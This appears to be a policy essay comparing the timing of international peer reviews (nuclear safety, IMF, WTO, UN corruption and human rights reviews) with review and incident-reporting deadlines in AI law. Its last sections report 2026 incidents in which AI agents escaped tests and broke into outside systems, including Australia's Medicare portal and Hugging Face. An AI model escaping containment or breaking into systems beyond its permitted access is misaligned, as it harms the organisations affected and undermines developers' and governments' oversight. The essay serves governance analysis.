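At their latest meeting, in April 2026, the members discussed reports that were due by 1 September 2025. The information in those reports will be at least three years and seven months old when the next meeting starts on 9 April 2029. Regular meetings took place every three years from 1999 to 2017, according to the German overview *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, but members then merged the eighth and ninth, so they held only one meeting between 2017 and 2026.

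Participation is uneven. The *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety shows that 13 of the 98 members sent no report, another 11 sent theirs late, and 33 asked no written questions. None of the 13 runs a nuclear power plant, so their missing reports matter less than they seem to. But China reported late, and Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, did not answer the questions it received.

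The members that did take part asked 5,481 written questions and received answers to all but 79. The discussion groups then identified 164 challenges and 57 suggestions for individual countries. Each group adopts its country reports by consensus, which presumably lets a government resist criticism it dislikes. At the time of the meeting, only 12 reports were public on the IAEA's website. The IAEA publishes each of the others 90 days after the meeting unless the country objects.

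### The reviews after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Three reactors lost their cooling, and radioactive material escaped. By coincidence, the Convention's fifth regular meeting opened in Vienna 24 days later. Governments had presumably written their reports for the meeting before the accident, so the reports would not have covered it.

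The Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety agreed to meet again about Fukushima, but not until 27 to 31 August 2012, more than 17 months after the accident (*Final Summary Report*, 2012). At this extraordinary meeting, they also considered whether the Convention itself still worked. They concluded, among other things, that countries should design and run plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to limit contamination outside the site, and that regulators should use this aim to find improvements at existing plants.

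The European Union moved faster. Two weeks after the accident its leaders asked for a safety check of every nuclear power plant in the EU, which became known as the stress tests. The Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Peer review report* (2012) describes how they worked:

- **24 May 2011:** The European Commission and the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG) agreed what the tests would cover: natural hazards such as floods and earthquakes, the loss of power or cooling, and the management of a severe accident.
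- **31 October 2011:** Plant operators finished assessing their own plants.
- **31 December 2011:** National regulators finished checking the operators' work and sent in their reports.
- **January and February 2012:** More than 70 reviewers from 24 European countries read the reports and asked over 2,000 questions. They then met in Luxembourg for two weeks, where each country had to answer to three specialist teams.
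- **March 2012:** Teams of eight began visiting the countries for three or four days each, including a visit to a plant that the team had chosen.
- **25 April 2012:** The board completed its final report, with a chapter on each country.

Seventeen countries took part: 15 EU members, Switzerland and Ukraine. Taking part was voluntary, but a national regulator could not block a finding. It could comment on the draft, and the reviewers decided the final text.

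The peer review took four months for all 17 countries, while FATF needs up to 18 months for one. It was quick partly because it covered only three topics and the operators had already done most of the analysis. The reviewers examined all the countries at once, so no country waited years for its turn and all the findings were equally recent. The operators' assessments were less than six months old when the report came out.

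But the Luxembourg meeting and the country visits alone took at least 1,100 person-days, and the board called the review an exceptional exercise that "cannot be reproduced frequently".

### What the regular reviews had not fixed

The regulators found no technical reason to shut down any plant, but almost every plant needed improvements. According to the European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012), the tests identified hundreds of upgrades. At four reactors, staff would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after a loss of all power or cooling. Ten reactors had no earthquake instruments on site.

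More worrying, many plants still lacked protections that countries had agreed on after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. These included equipment to prevent hydrogen explosions that could break the reactor's containment, the last barrier against a radioactive release. The Convention's members had held four regular reviews before Fukushima, but these measures were still not in place everywhere.

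National regulators probably already knew about many of the gaps, since they license and inspect the plants. In the stress tests, every operator answered the same specific questions, outsiders looked at some of the answers, and the results were published while the public was paying attention. The three-yearly reviews rely on general reports, so asking more precise questions would probably have exposed more gaps than holding the reviews more often.

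Japan is an even clearer case of a known danger that regular review failed to correct. After a flood struck the Blayais nuclear plant in France in 1999, European countries considerably strengthened their plants against extreme natural events. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that Japanese operators knew about this and that the owner of Fukushima Daiichi could and should have upgraded the plant. Japan's regulator had not reviewed the owner's computer simulations. Čavoški argues that Japan was breaking the Convention, partly because its regulator was not independent enough, and that the Convention's monitoring was ineffective.

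The European reviewers did more follow-up than the Convention normally requires. ENSREG agreed an action plan in July 2012, and each country had to publish its own by the end of the year. Reviewers from other countries then examined these plans, and a report on the results followed on 28 May 2013, according to the French regulator, ASN.

The upgrades themselves took longer and cost much more than the review. The European Commission expected them to cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor and €10 billion to €25 billion in total. (Multiplying the first range by the EU's 132 reactors gives €4 billion to €26 billion, so the Commission evidently did not expect many reactors to be at the cheap end.)

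### The European rules of 2014

EU law already required each country to have its regulator and legal framework peer reviewed. After the stress tests, the EU added reviews of technical topics and reviews after a serious accident. The Council of the EU's *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2014) sets three different timings:

- At least every ten years, each country must assess its own regulator and legal framework and invite experts from abroad to review them.
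- At least every six years, all the countries must review one another on a single technical topic. The first of these topical peer reviews had to start in 2017.
- After an accident serious enough to require emergency or protective measures for the public outside the site, the country concerned must invite an international peer review "without undue delay".

Institutions are reviewed less often than technical topics, which makes sense if laws and regulators change less than plants and knowledge do. Countries can also choose a topic in response to recent incidents or new technology, so the questions can change even when the review dates are fixed.

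The topics so far have been sensible, but the reviews have been slow. The first, on ageing reactors, had 19 participating countries and produced a final report in October 2018. Regulators wrote their national action plans during 2019 (Council of the EU, 2022). The second, on fire protection, ran from 2021 to 2025 with 22 countries and identified 54 areas for improvement at the national level. One reason for choosing fire, according to ENSREG's *Topical Peer Reviews*, was that the stress tests had not covered it. The third review will run from 2027 to 2031, and regulators are still discussing its topic.

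By 2031, the countries will have reviewed three topics in about 15 years. That is fast enough for pipes, concrete and fire doors. A topical review of how AI developers contain a model during tests could also have every country answer the same questions at once, but it would have to finish in months.

A more serious limitation is that the accident clause applies only to the country where the accident happened. It would not have required any European country to invite a review after Fukushima. The stress tests happened because political leaders asked for them. The Blayais flood revealed the weakness 11 years before Fukushima, but the clause would have covered it only if the authorities had needed to protect people outside the plant.

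An AI body that copied the clause would have the same problem, but worse. Developers offer the same model in many countries, so a failure in one country may be a warning to all of them. The trigger would have to cover failures abroad and close calls, including incidents in which an AI agent escaped a test but did little damage.

### The price of waiting for an accident

A review set off by an accident can draw on political attention and fresh evidence that a scheduled one rarely has, but it comes only after the accident has done its damage. Even at the Commission's highest estimate, upgrading all six reactors at a plant the size of Fukushima Daiichi would have cost about €1.2 billion, surely far less than the loss of the plant, the clean-up and the displacement of the people who lived nearby.

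Waiting for an accident before reviewing safety also tends to focus the review on that accident. The stress tests covered floods, earthquakes and loss of power because those had mattered at Fukushima. They left out fire, which regulators took up ten years later. They also left out emergency planning outside the plants, although 111 of the EU's reactors had more than 100,000 people living within 30 km. Governments left security against attacks to a separate group that did not examine individual plants.

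Reactors change little during a review. The European peer review ended 411 days after the accident, and its findings still applied to the plants that operators had assessed the previous autumn. METR has estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every 89 to 131 days. If that pace continued, models could complete tasks nine to 25 times as long after 411 days. If reviewers took that long after an AI accident, their advice would be about models that most developers had already replaced.

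## Reviews that cover nearly every country: the IMF, the WTO and two United Nations mechanisms

The European stress tests were quick partly because only 17 countries took part. Other reviews cover almost every country, and the bodies that run them handle the workload differently. The International Monetary Fund employs its own reviewers, and the World Trade Organization reviews large traders more often than small ones. The UN's corruption review depends on officials on loan from governments and has fallen years behind, while its human rights review allows three and a half hours per country.

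### Yearly reviews by the IMF's own staff

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble and monitors the world economy. Its founding treaty obliges its roughly 190 members to discuss their economic policies with it. These discussions are called Article IV consultations, after the article that requires them, and normally take place once a year. A team of IMF economists visits the country, questions the finance ministry and the central bank, and writes a report. Other governments then discuss the report through the directors who represent them on the IMF's Executive Board.

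The IMF has roughly 3,000 staff, though many of them work on loans, training or research. If it borrowed five or six experts for each review, as FATF does, it would need 950 to 1,140 every year.

Not every country has a yearly review. Under IMF rules, most kinds of IMF loan automatically move the borrowing country to a 24-month cycle. The IMF still checks borrowers through separate reviews of their loan programmes, and it shortens the cycle if a programme review stays unfinished. Other countries can move to a longer cycle only if they consent.

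The IMF (2026) publishes a list of members whose consultation is more than 18 months overdue, most recently as of 30 June 2026. For a yearly consultation, that delay means a gap of at least two and a half years. An earlier list, IMF's *延迟完成第四条磋商或强制性金融稳定评估超过18个月的国际货币基金组织成员国名单*, groups the reasons for delay, which include waiting to combine the consultation with a loan request and needing more talks with the government. In one case, staff held discussions in December 2021 but never sent their report to the Board because war had made their economic analysis obsolete. An AI body might also have to drop a draft if a new capability made it obsolete, which would leave an even older report as the latest one available.

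Yearly reviews can also miss the main danger. In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that the Fund had given few clear warnings before the 2008 financial crisis, although it had reviewed the United States and Britain every year. The office partly blamed groupthink. It also found that IMF economists were uncomfortable challenging officials in rich countries, who had better data and knew their own markets better. AI reviewers would probably also be uncomfortable challenging a government that works closely with a leading developer.

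Critics still question how much the consultations achieve. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wants the IMF's main global publications to refer explicitly to its findings on individual countries, which suggests that they rarely do. *The IMF's upcoming surveillance review* (2025), from the campaign group Bretton Woods Project, accuses the Fund of past failures and calls for compulsory assessments of the effects of its policies.

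The IMF examines most countries every year but reconsiders what to look for only about every five years. The IMF says its 2021 review of its own monitoring set four priorities, including confronting risks and limiting the damage that one country's problems do to others. The next review was due in 2025, but its report had still not reached the Board when the Atlantic Council commented in 2026. For AI, how often reviewers reconsider what to look for would matter at least as much as how often they examine each country.

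### The WTO's three speeds

The World Trade Organization (WTO) sets the rules for most international trade. It reviews its members' trade policies mainly to make them more transparent. According to *Monitoring Trade Policies/Measures*, by Japan's economy ministry (METI), the government under review submits a detailed report and the WTO's permanent Secretariat prepares another.

The interval between reviews depends on a member's share of world trade. KEI, a nonprofit that follows trade policy, sets out the rule and the change that took effect on 1 January 2019:

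| Members, by share of world trade | Interval before 2019 | Interval since 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four largest (EU, United States, China, Japan) | 2 years | 3 years |
| Next 16 | 4 years | 5 years |
| All others | 6 years | 7 years |

The WTO can give the least developed countries longer still.

Members agreed to the longer intervals in July 2017 because they could not keep up with the old ones. The WTO had gained many members since 1995, and the European Commission called the resulting burden on governments and the Secretariat unsustainable. Edwards's *Changing the TPRM* describes a growing backlog of countries waiting for reviews.

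The size of the problem is easy to estimate. The WTO had 164 members in 2018. Counting the EU and its 28 countries as one leaves 136 members to review, and the old rule then required about 25 reviews a year:

4/2 + 16/4 + 116/6 ≈ 25

The WTO reviewed 18 members in 2018, according to its *Annual Report 2019* (2019). The new rule requires about 21 reviews a year, so at its 2018 pace the WTO would still have fallen behind unless it gave the poorest countries extra time.

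The WTO lengthened every member's review interval by one year, which makes the average finding six months older. The extra year lengthened the interval by half for the largest traders but by only a sixth for the smallest. Reviewing the four largest traders every three years instead of every two saves only two reviews in each three-year period. The WTO could have kept the old interval for them with almost no extra work, though other governments might have objected to being the only ones whose reviews became less frequent.

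### A five-year corruption review that took ten

The UN Convention against Corruption (UNCAC) has about 190 member states. The review mechanism they set up in 2009 is a full peer review. The UNCAC Coalition, a network of campaign groups, describes the procedure in *Implementation Review Mechanism (IRM)*. The country under review first fills in a long self-assessment. Experts from two other countries, chosen by lot, then study its answers. One of those two countries must be from the same region as the country under review. The experts usually visit, but only if the country agrees. Their report is 80 to 300 pages long. The reviewers and the country must agree on the text, and the country decides whether to publish more than a summary of 7 to 12 pages.

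The founding resolution, which UNODC (the UN Office on Drugs and Crime) publishes, planned two cycles of five years each. A quarter of the countries would take their turn in each of the first four years of a cycle, leaving the fifth year to absorb delays. One spare year was not nearly enough:

| Cycle | Subjects | Planned end | Reviews finished by June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Criminal law and international co-operation | 2015 | 181 of 190 (95%) |
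| Second | Prevention and the recovery of stolen assets | June 2021 | 131 of 190 (69%) |

The figures for 2026 come from the UNCAC Coalition's *Yearly NGO briefing on the margins of the 17th IRG* (2026). By 2021, when the second cycle should have ended, reviewers had completed only 31 of 188 reports, according to *The NGO briefing on the margins of the 12th UNCAC IRG*, also from the UNCAC Coalition.

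Governments responded by extending the second cycle, first in December 2019, to June 2024, and again four years later, to June 2026. With the second extension, they also lowered the goal to at least 70% of reviews (UNCAC Conference of the States Parties, *Further extension of the second cycle of the Mechanism*, 2023). In June 2026 the UN staff who support the reviews said the target had been met. But 131 is slightly less than 70% of 190, so they were probably counting some of the 17 summaries that still awaited approval.

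The pandemic caused some of the delay, since country visits could not resume until late 2021, but governments had already granted the first extension before it began. The main problem seems to be that each review has to wait for several governments. In July 2022, more than 43 countries had still not returned their self-assessment, and about 5% had not named an official to handle the review (UNCAC Coalition, 2022). Four years later, the UN staff again blamed late self-assessments and slow approval of the finished texts, along with a lack of money.

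*How to make the UN Convention against Corruption's Implementation Review Mechanism*, by the anti-corruption research centre U4, helps explain why governments are slow. U4 interviewed officials and campaigners and found that one civil servant usually handles the whole review for the country under examination. If that person moves to another post or gets a more urgent task, the work stops. Reviewing countries also submit their reports late. The sample was small, but the findings fit the official explanation.

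Countries wait a long time for reviews that do not go into much depth. U4 says the reports mostly assess whether the right laws exist and do not test whether those laws work. Unlike FATF, the mechanism has no meeting where other members debate a country's report.

In December 2025 governments agreed on a second phase, which starts in 2027 and again consists of two five-year cycles. According to UNCAC Coalition's *Analysis of CoSP11 resolution on the next phase of the IRM*, reviewers will check what countries have done about earlier findings and what other measures they have taken. These checks are overdue, since many of the first reviews are 10 to 15 years old. A country whose criminal law came up for review in 2011 could wait until 2031 for another review of it.

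The new phase has some sensible changes, though progress reports after a review remain voluntary. UN staff have proposed a 13-month timetable for each review, with more time for the steps that usually run late. Governments will draw lots for all the reviews at the start of the cycle, so most countries will have at least a year's notice. A special session in November 2026 adopted the new review documents, as Huter (2026) reports in *Coalition Welcomes The Adoption Of The Documents For The Next Phase*.

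Even so, finishing about 190 reviews in five years means completing about 38 a year, up from about 20 a year between 2021 and 2026. Governments have also told countries to finish their overdue first-phase reviews by the end of 2027, so the same officials will have to handle the backlog and the new reviews at the same time.

A similar scheme for the UN treaty on organised crime is doing worse. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (2026) says that after six years the scheme is paralysed by a lack of both money and political will.

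### Three and a half hours for each country

The UN's Human Rights Council has kept to its schedule much better. In its Universal Periodic Review, governments question each UN member about its human rights record roughly every four and a half years. According to Shukla (2026), *Fortify accountability fulcrums like UPR to deliver on gender equality*, the first cycle ran from 2008 to 2011, the second from 2012 to 2016 and the third from 2017 to 2022. The fourth is due to end in 2027. The Council has completed three reviews of almost every country in less time than the corruption mechanism has taken over its first two cycles.

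It does this by requiring much less of the reviewers. They read a report by the government, a compilation of UN information and a summary of submissions from campaign groups and others, and then meet the government for three and a half hours. They do not visit the country. Any UN member can speak and make recommendations, and the review still goes ahead if a few delegations come unprepared.

The reviews produce very long lists of recommendations. UPR Info's *UPR adoptions 61st session HRC key highlights* (2026) counts 2,967 recommendations to the 13 countries that completed their reviews in March 2026. The average was 228 per country, or more than one for every minute of the session, and Libya received 334. The countries accepted 79% of the recommendations, but acceptance is only a promise to act. FATF gives each country a much shorter list of key actions and later checks each one.

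In *Strengthening the Universal Periodic Review* (2026), UPR Info, a nonprofit that promotes the review, complains that even the final stage, when a country tells the Council which recommendations it accepts, often becomes a formality in which everyone repeats earlier statements. It suggests letting governments submit recommendations in writing beforehand, so that they can support one another's proposals and use the session for questions. The Council could make such changes in the gap between the fourth and fifth cycles in 2027. Written recommendations would also save staff time when the UN is short of money. ISHR's *UN financial crisis* tracks how the shortage has affected the UN's human rights work since 2024.

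*Achieving universality* (2026) notes that the UN human rights office has been proud of the review's "record 100% participation". That record is now in doubt because the United States did not take part when its turn came in November 2025. The Council moved the US review to November 2026. The rules specify only that the Council will deal with persistent non-cooperation "as appropriate".

UPR Info opposes reviewing a country in its absence, because the review is supposed to be a dialogue. It would instead bar the absent country from reviewing others until it had completed its own review. ICAO has a stronger remedy, because it can record a finding against a country that ignores a request for information. Where reviewers lack a similar power, a country can postpone criticism by staying away.

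### Depth, coverage and punctuality

The four reviews differ most in how many people have to finish their part before a report can appear:

| Review | Who does most of the work | Planned interval | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMF | Permanent staff | Usually 1 year | Some members more than 18 months overdue |
| WTO | Permanent staff and the government under review | 3, 5 or 7 years | Longer intervals since 2019 because of a backlog |
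| Corruption convention | Experts from two other countries | 5 years per cycle | Second cycle 69% complete five years after its first deadline |
| Human rights | Diplomats at a short meeting | About 4.5 years | Three cycles complete |

Suppose each government meets its deadlines 80% of the time, independently of the others. An IMF consultation depends mainly on one government, so it would be on time in 80% of cases, while a corruption review depends on three and would be on time in only 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The real figures are unknown, but adding peer reviewers can make a review slower in this way even though each has less to do.

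Permanent staff can work on reviews full-time, answer to one employer for their deadlines, and remember what a country promised in its last review. Borrowed experts know how a regulator works from the inside, and they take what they learn back to their own ministries. They cost the organisation less, but their governments can recall them, and for most of them the review is a side job.

Permanent staff do not guarantee that reviews happen on time, as the WTO's backlog shows. Timely reviews also require funding for enough staff, and governments must supply information and attend meetings. The IMF manages yearly reviews partly because it is much better funded than the UN mechanisms.

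None of the four manages to review nearly every country thoroughly and on schedule without a large staff. The IMF comes closest. The human rights review lacks depth, the corruption mechanism fell behind schedule, and the WTO chose to review most countries less often.

### If all UN members had to follow AI safety standards

The UN has 193 members, so a body that reviewed all of them at FATF's pace of six to nine reports a year would need 21 to 32 years for one round. Most of that effort would go to countries where nobody trains frontier models, since nearly all the leading models come from companies in the United States and China.

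Applying the WTO's intervals would still leave the body with a heavy workload. With four countries reviewed every three years, 16 every five years and the other 173 every seven, it would have to complete about 29 reviews a year, 25 of them in the lowest tier. Moving the top four to yearly reviews would add fewer than three a year. Frequent reviews of the few countries that matter most would therefore add little work, and most of the workload of a universal scheme would come from covering everyone else.

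The WTO is also a useful political precedent. The United States and China both accept more frequent reviews there than most members, because the schedule depends on a published measure and nobody has to accuse them of anything. An AI body could, for instance, rank countries by the computing power on their territory, if it could get reliable figures from the companies that own the data centres.

The ranking would need frequent updates. A country's share of world trade usually changes slowly, but one large data centre could turn a minor AI country into an important one. If Arvenia opened such a site a year after its review, a seven-year interval would leave the site unexamined for another six years.

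There are still good reasons to include countries without a frontier developer. If the rules skipped them, a company could move its training there, as FATF feared crypto firms would move to countries without rules. These countries may also want a say in standards that affect their access to chips and models, and they are more likely to accept standards that apply to everyone. But most of them do not need a two-week visit. A short written check could establish whether the country has any large data centres, which office is responsible for them and whom to call after an incident.

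Choosing the reviewing countries at random would work badly. If 20 of the 193 countries had staff who could evaluate a frontier model, only about one in five two-country teams would include any of those 20. Leaving the work to the 20 would also be a problem, because some of them would be rivals with a strong interest in each other's technology. The United States and China would probably accept permanent staff more easily, although Trager and colleagues' worry that international inspectors could carry away technical secrets would still apply.

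*The Process Performance of the WTO Trade Policy Review Mechanism* (Karlas and Parízek, 2019), a survey of the WTO's first 20 years, measures both how many countries took part and how much trade they accounted for. An AI body would need a similar measure, because a count of countries alone could mislead. If only the United States stayed away, participation would still be over 99%, but the reviews would miss the country where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

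## Review duties in existing AI rules, and the test of the 2026 incidents

AI rules already set many deadlines for reports, audits and updates, but most apply to companies and very few to countries. Some apply to the rule itself or to the science behind it. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems, and the dates of those incidents show how long governments took to find out and respond.

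### Deadlines in the European Union

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to review the Act itself. Under Article 112, the Commission considers once a year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By 2 August 2028, it must evaluate how well its enforcement body, the AI Office, works. It must report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that, an interval only somewhat shorter than FATF's six-year round.

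The Commission can change the compute threshold sooner. The 2024 text presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can amend this figure by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, a period they can extend by another three. With time for drafting, a new threshold would probably take at least half a year, which is much quicker than new legislation but still slow for a compute threshold.

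The Act also allows for a warning about a new capability. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU. The panel has 60 members and had held its first meeting by early August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can send an alert without an accident or a change in the law, a case that FATF's clause on diminished compliance and ICAO's safety concerns both leave out. But an alert can only lead the AI Office to look at a model and its developer, and doesn't start a review of any country.

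Article 70 of the EU AI Act comes closest to peer review. Every two years, each EU country must report on the money and staff of its national AI authorities and say whether they are adequate. The Commission passes these reports to a board of national representatives, which can make recommendations. The article does not require anyone to visit the country or rate it. The reports also contain little about frontier AI, because the AI Office in Brussels supervises the developers of general-purpose models and the national authorities mostly deal with other systems.

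For companies, the most detailed deadlines are in the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Signatories assess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months and generally update the safety report on their most capable models at least every six. The Act itself only says that developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", a phrase that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes from Article 55. The code turns this into days, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

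- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

### Deadlines in American state laws

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

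SB 53 also requires California's technology department to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of terms such as "frontier model". The legislature would still have to pass any change. The EU's evaluation, by comparison, happens every four years.

New York's RAISE Act, which starts in January 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The Illinois law adds yearly independent audits of large developers, but only from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could be the most useful of these duties for a foreign reviewer, because someone outside the company would have checked its claims.

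Reporting duties for general-purpose AI are still new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted any by July 2025. A comparison of SB 53 with the EU AI Act, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that neither law requires developers to report near misses. Neither law has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

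California's SB 53 excludes many near misses. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. When a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into a foreign government's server and hurt nobody would probably not qualify.

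### Deadlines in international agreements

The Council of Europe's AI convention requires each party to report, within two years of joining and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the convention. The parties decide the format and process, so they could turn the reports into something like peer review. But the convention is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so a country could report fully without mentioning whether its regulator can evaluate a frontier model.

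The OECD runs a reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process. Developers fill in a questionnaire about how they follow the G7's code of conduct and update their answers every year. The first set of reports, in April 2025, covered around 20 organisations. Taking part is voluntary, and the OECD does not check the answers.

Two expert bodies review the science of AI. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. The UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel in August 2025 to write a yearly summary report. Neither rates countries, but both could help a review body keep its questions up to date. The short updates are probably a better model for that than a yearly report, which can miss most of a year's progress.

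| Source of the duty | What someone checks | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | The rule | Partly every year, fully every 4 years from 2029 |
| EU AI Act, scientific panel | A model | Whenever the panel sends an alert |
| EU AI Act, Article 70 | A country's AI authorities | Every 2 years, by self-report |
| EU code of practice | A company and its models | Every 6 to 12 months; incidents within 2 to 15 days |
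| California's SB 53 | A company | Every year; incidents within 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | The rule's definitions | Every year |
| New York's RAISE Act | A company | Incidents within 72 hours, from 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A company | Yearly audit, from 2028 |
| Council of Europe convention | A country | Within 2 years of joining, then periodically, by self-report |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | A company | Every year, voluntary |
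| International AI Safety Report | The science | About every year |
| UN scientific panel | The science | Every year |

Only two of these duties apply to countries, and in both cases the country reports on itself.

### Scoring countries from public documents

Independent researchers have begun to fill part of this gap at much lower cost. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of frontier AI, using 22 indicators in areas such as law, institutions, evaluation and incident reporting. The researchers used public information available up to 31 August 2026 and published in November, two to three months later. They plan a report every year. If they keep to this schedule, their latest findings should never be much more than 15 months old.

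Their definition of frontier AI refers to capabilities and has no fixed compute threshold, which should help it stay current. Most of the countries did relatively well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

This kind of scoring can't show whether anyone reads the incident reports that a law requires. Independence is another concern, because the organisation is based in Beijing, the writing group comes from Chinese institutions, and the contributors include staff of AI developers such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The study also has a co-lead from the University of Cambridge and contributors from several other countries, and it includes a warning not to treat the results as a ranking. Still, a government that did badly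 would have an easy excuse to dismiss the results. FATF's members can't do that as easily, because they agreed the method and supply the assessors.

Schwab and colleagues record individual legal provisions instead of scoring countries. They published in August 2026, using data from 30 July. Of their 20 jurisdictions, 16 had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. They also found that countries mostly handle incident reports through channels built for other purposes, and Australia provided an example a few weeks later.

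### The Medicare breach

The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian body, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords.

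OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching the records of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia's public address for cybersecurity tips. Staff found the email in a daily sweep the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the country's cybersecurity co-ordinators learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

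| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI has not yet documented the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI has documented it but told no one in the Australian government | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The email waits in the inbox | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| Services Australia knows, but the Prime Minister's office does not | 11 to 19 September | About 8 days |

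The public heard a few days later. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the UN and complained to OpenAI's chief executive. Three other government systems may also have been affected. The headline of Kobie (2026), *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, sums up Albanese's view of the delay.

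Probably no AI law required OpenAI to tell Australia about the breach. Australia has no dedicated AI safety law, though the government plans to introduce one in 2027. Its general rules on data breaches mostly put the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data, which in this case did not know about the breach. California's definition of a critical safety incident probably didn't cover the breach, since nobody was hurt. The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches might have applied, but OpenAI would have had to report to the EU's AI Office, which had no clear duty to tell Australia.

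A stricter deadline would have removed only part of the delay, because all the American and European reporting periods start when the company discovers the incident. New York's 72-hour rule would have required OpenAI to report by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did, and California's 15-day rule by 27 August, 14 days earlier. Even under the 72-hour rule, Australia might not have heard about the breach for up to 57 days, because OpenAI took up to 54 days to document it.

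A duty to check the logs of internal agents every week could have saved more time than any change to the reporting deadline, because OpenAI had the evidence from the first day.

On 24 September, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) and other articles reported the government's announcement, so an international review could have begun by then. If an AI body had followed ICAO's periods for a significant safety concern, with 15 days for a committee to confirm the problem and 15 for the country to respond, it would have had an answer by 24 October. If OpenAI had told the body within 72 hours of documenting the breach, the answer would have arrived by 14 September, before the Australian Prime Minister's office learned of the incident.

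It isn't obvious which country should have answered reviewers' questions. The agent belonged to an American company, so reviewers would have asked why no US rule required the company to notify a foreign government it had harmed. They would also have asked Australia about its inbox.

### Anthropic's disclosures

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 23 July, Anthropic started searching its own test records and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached real organisations' systems. It told two of the three affected organisations on 27 July but could not contact the third.

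The company moved quickly once it looked, but the earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office of Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives who had written to both companies, pointed this out. As with the Medicare breach, most of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident.

The timing also suggests that one company's disclosure can help another find its own problems. Anthropic already had the records and apparently reviewed them because of OpenAI's announcement. If an international body had confidentially passed on an early warning, several developers might have searched their records weeks sooner.

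On 31 July, the day after Anthropic's first public disclosure, a European Commission official said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. It is less clear what other governments knew. Rep. Casar had asked Anthropic how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year, and whether it had told any government body. Casar's office says Anthropic's reply did not address the question.

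The duty to report was uncertain here too. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the EU Act, but that similar incidents in future may not be covered. A later case, known as "RubyGems", supports this concern. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

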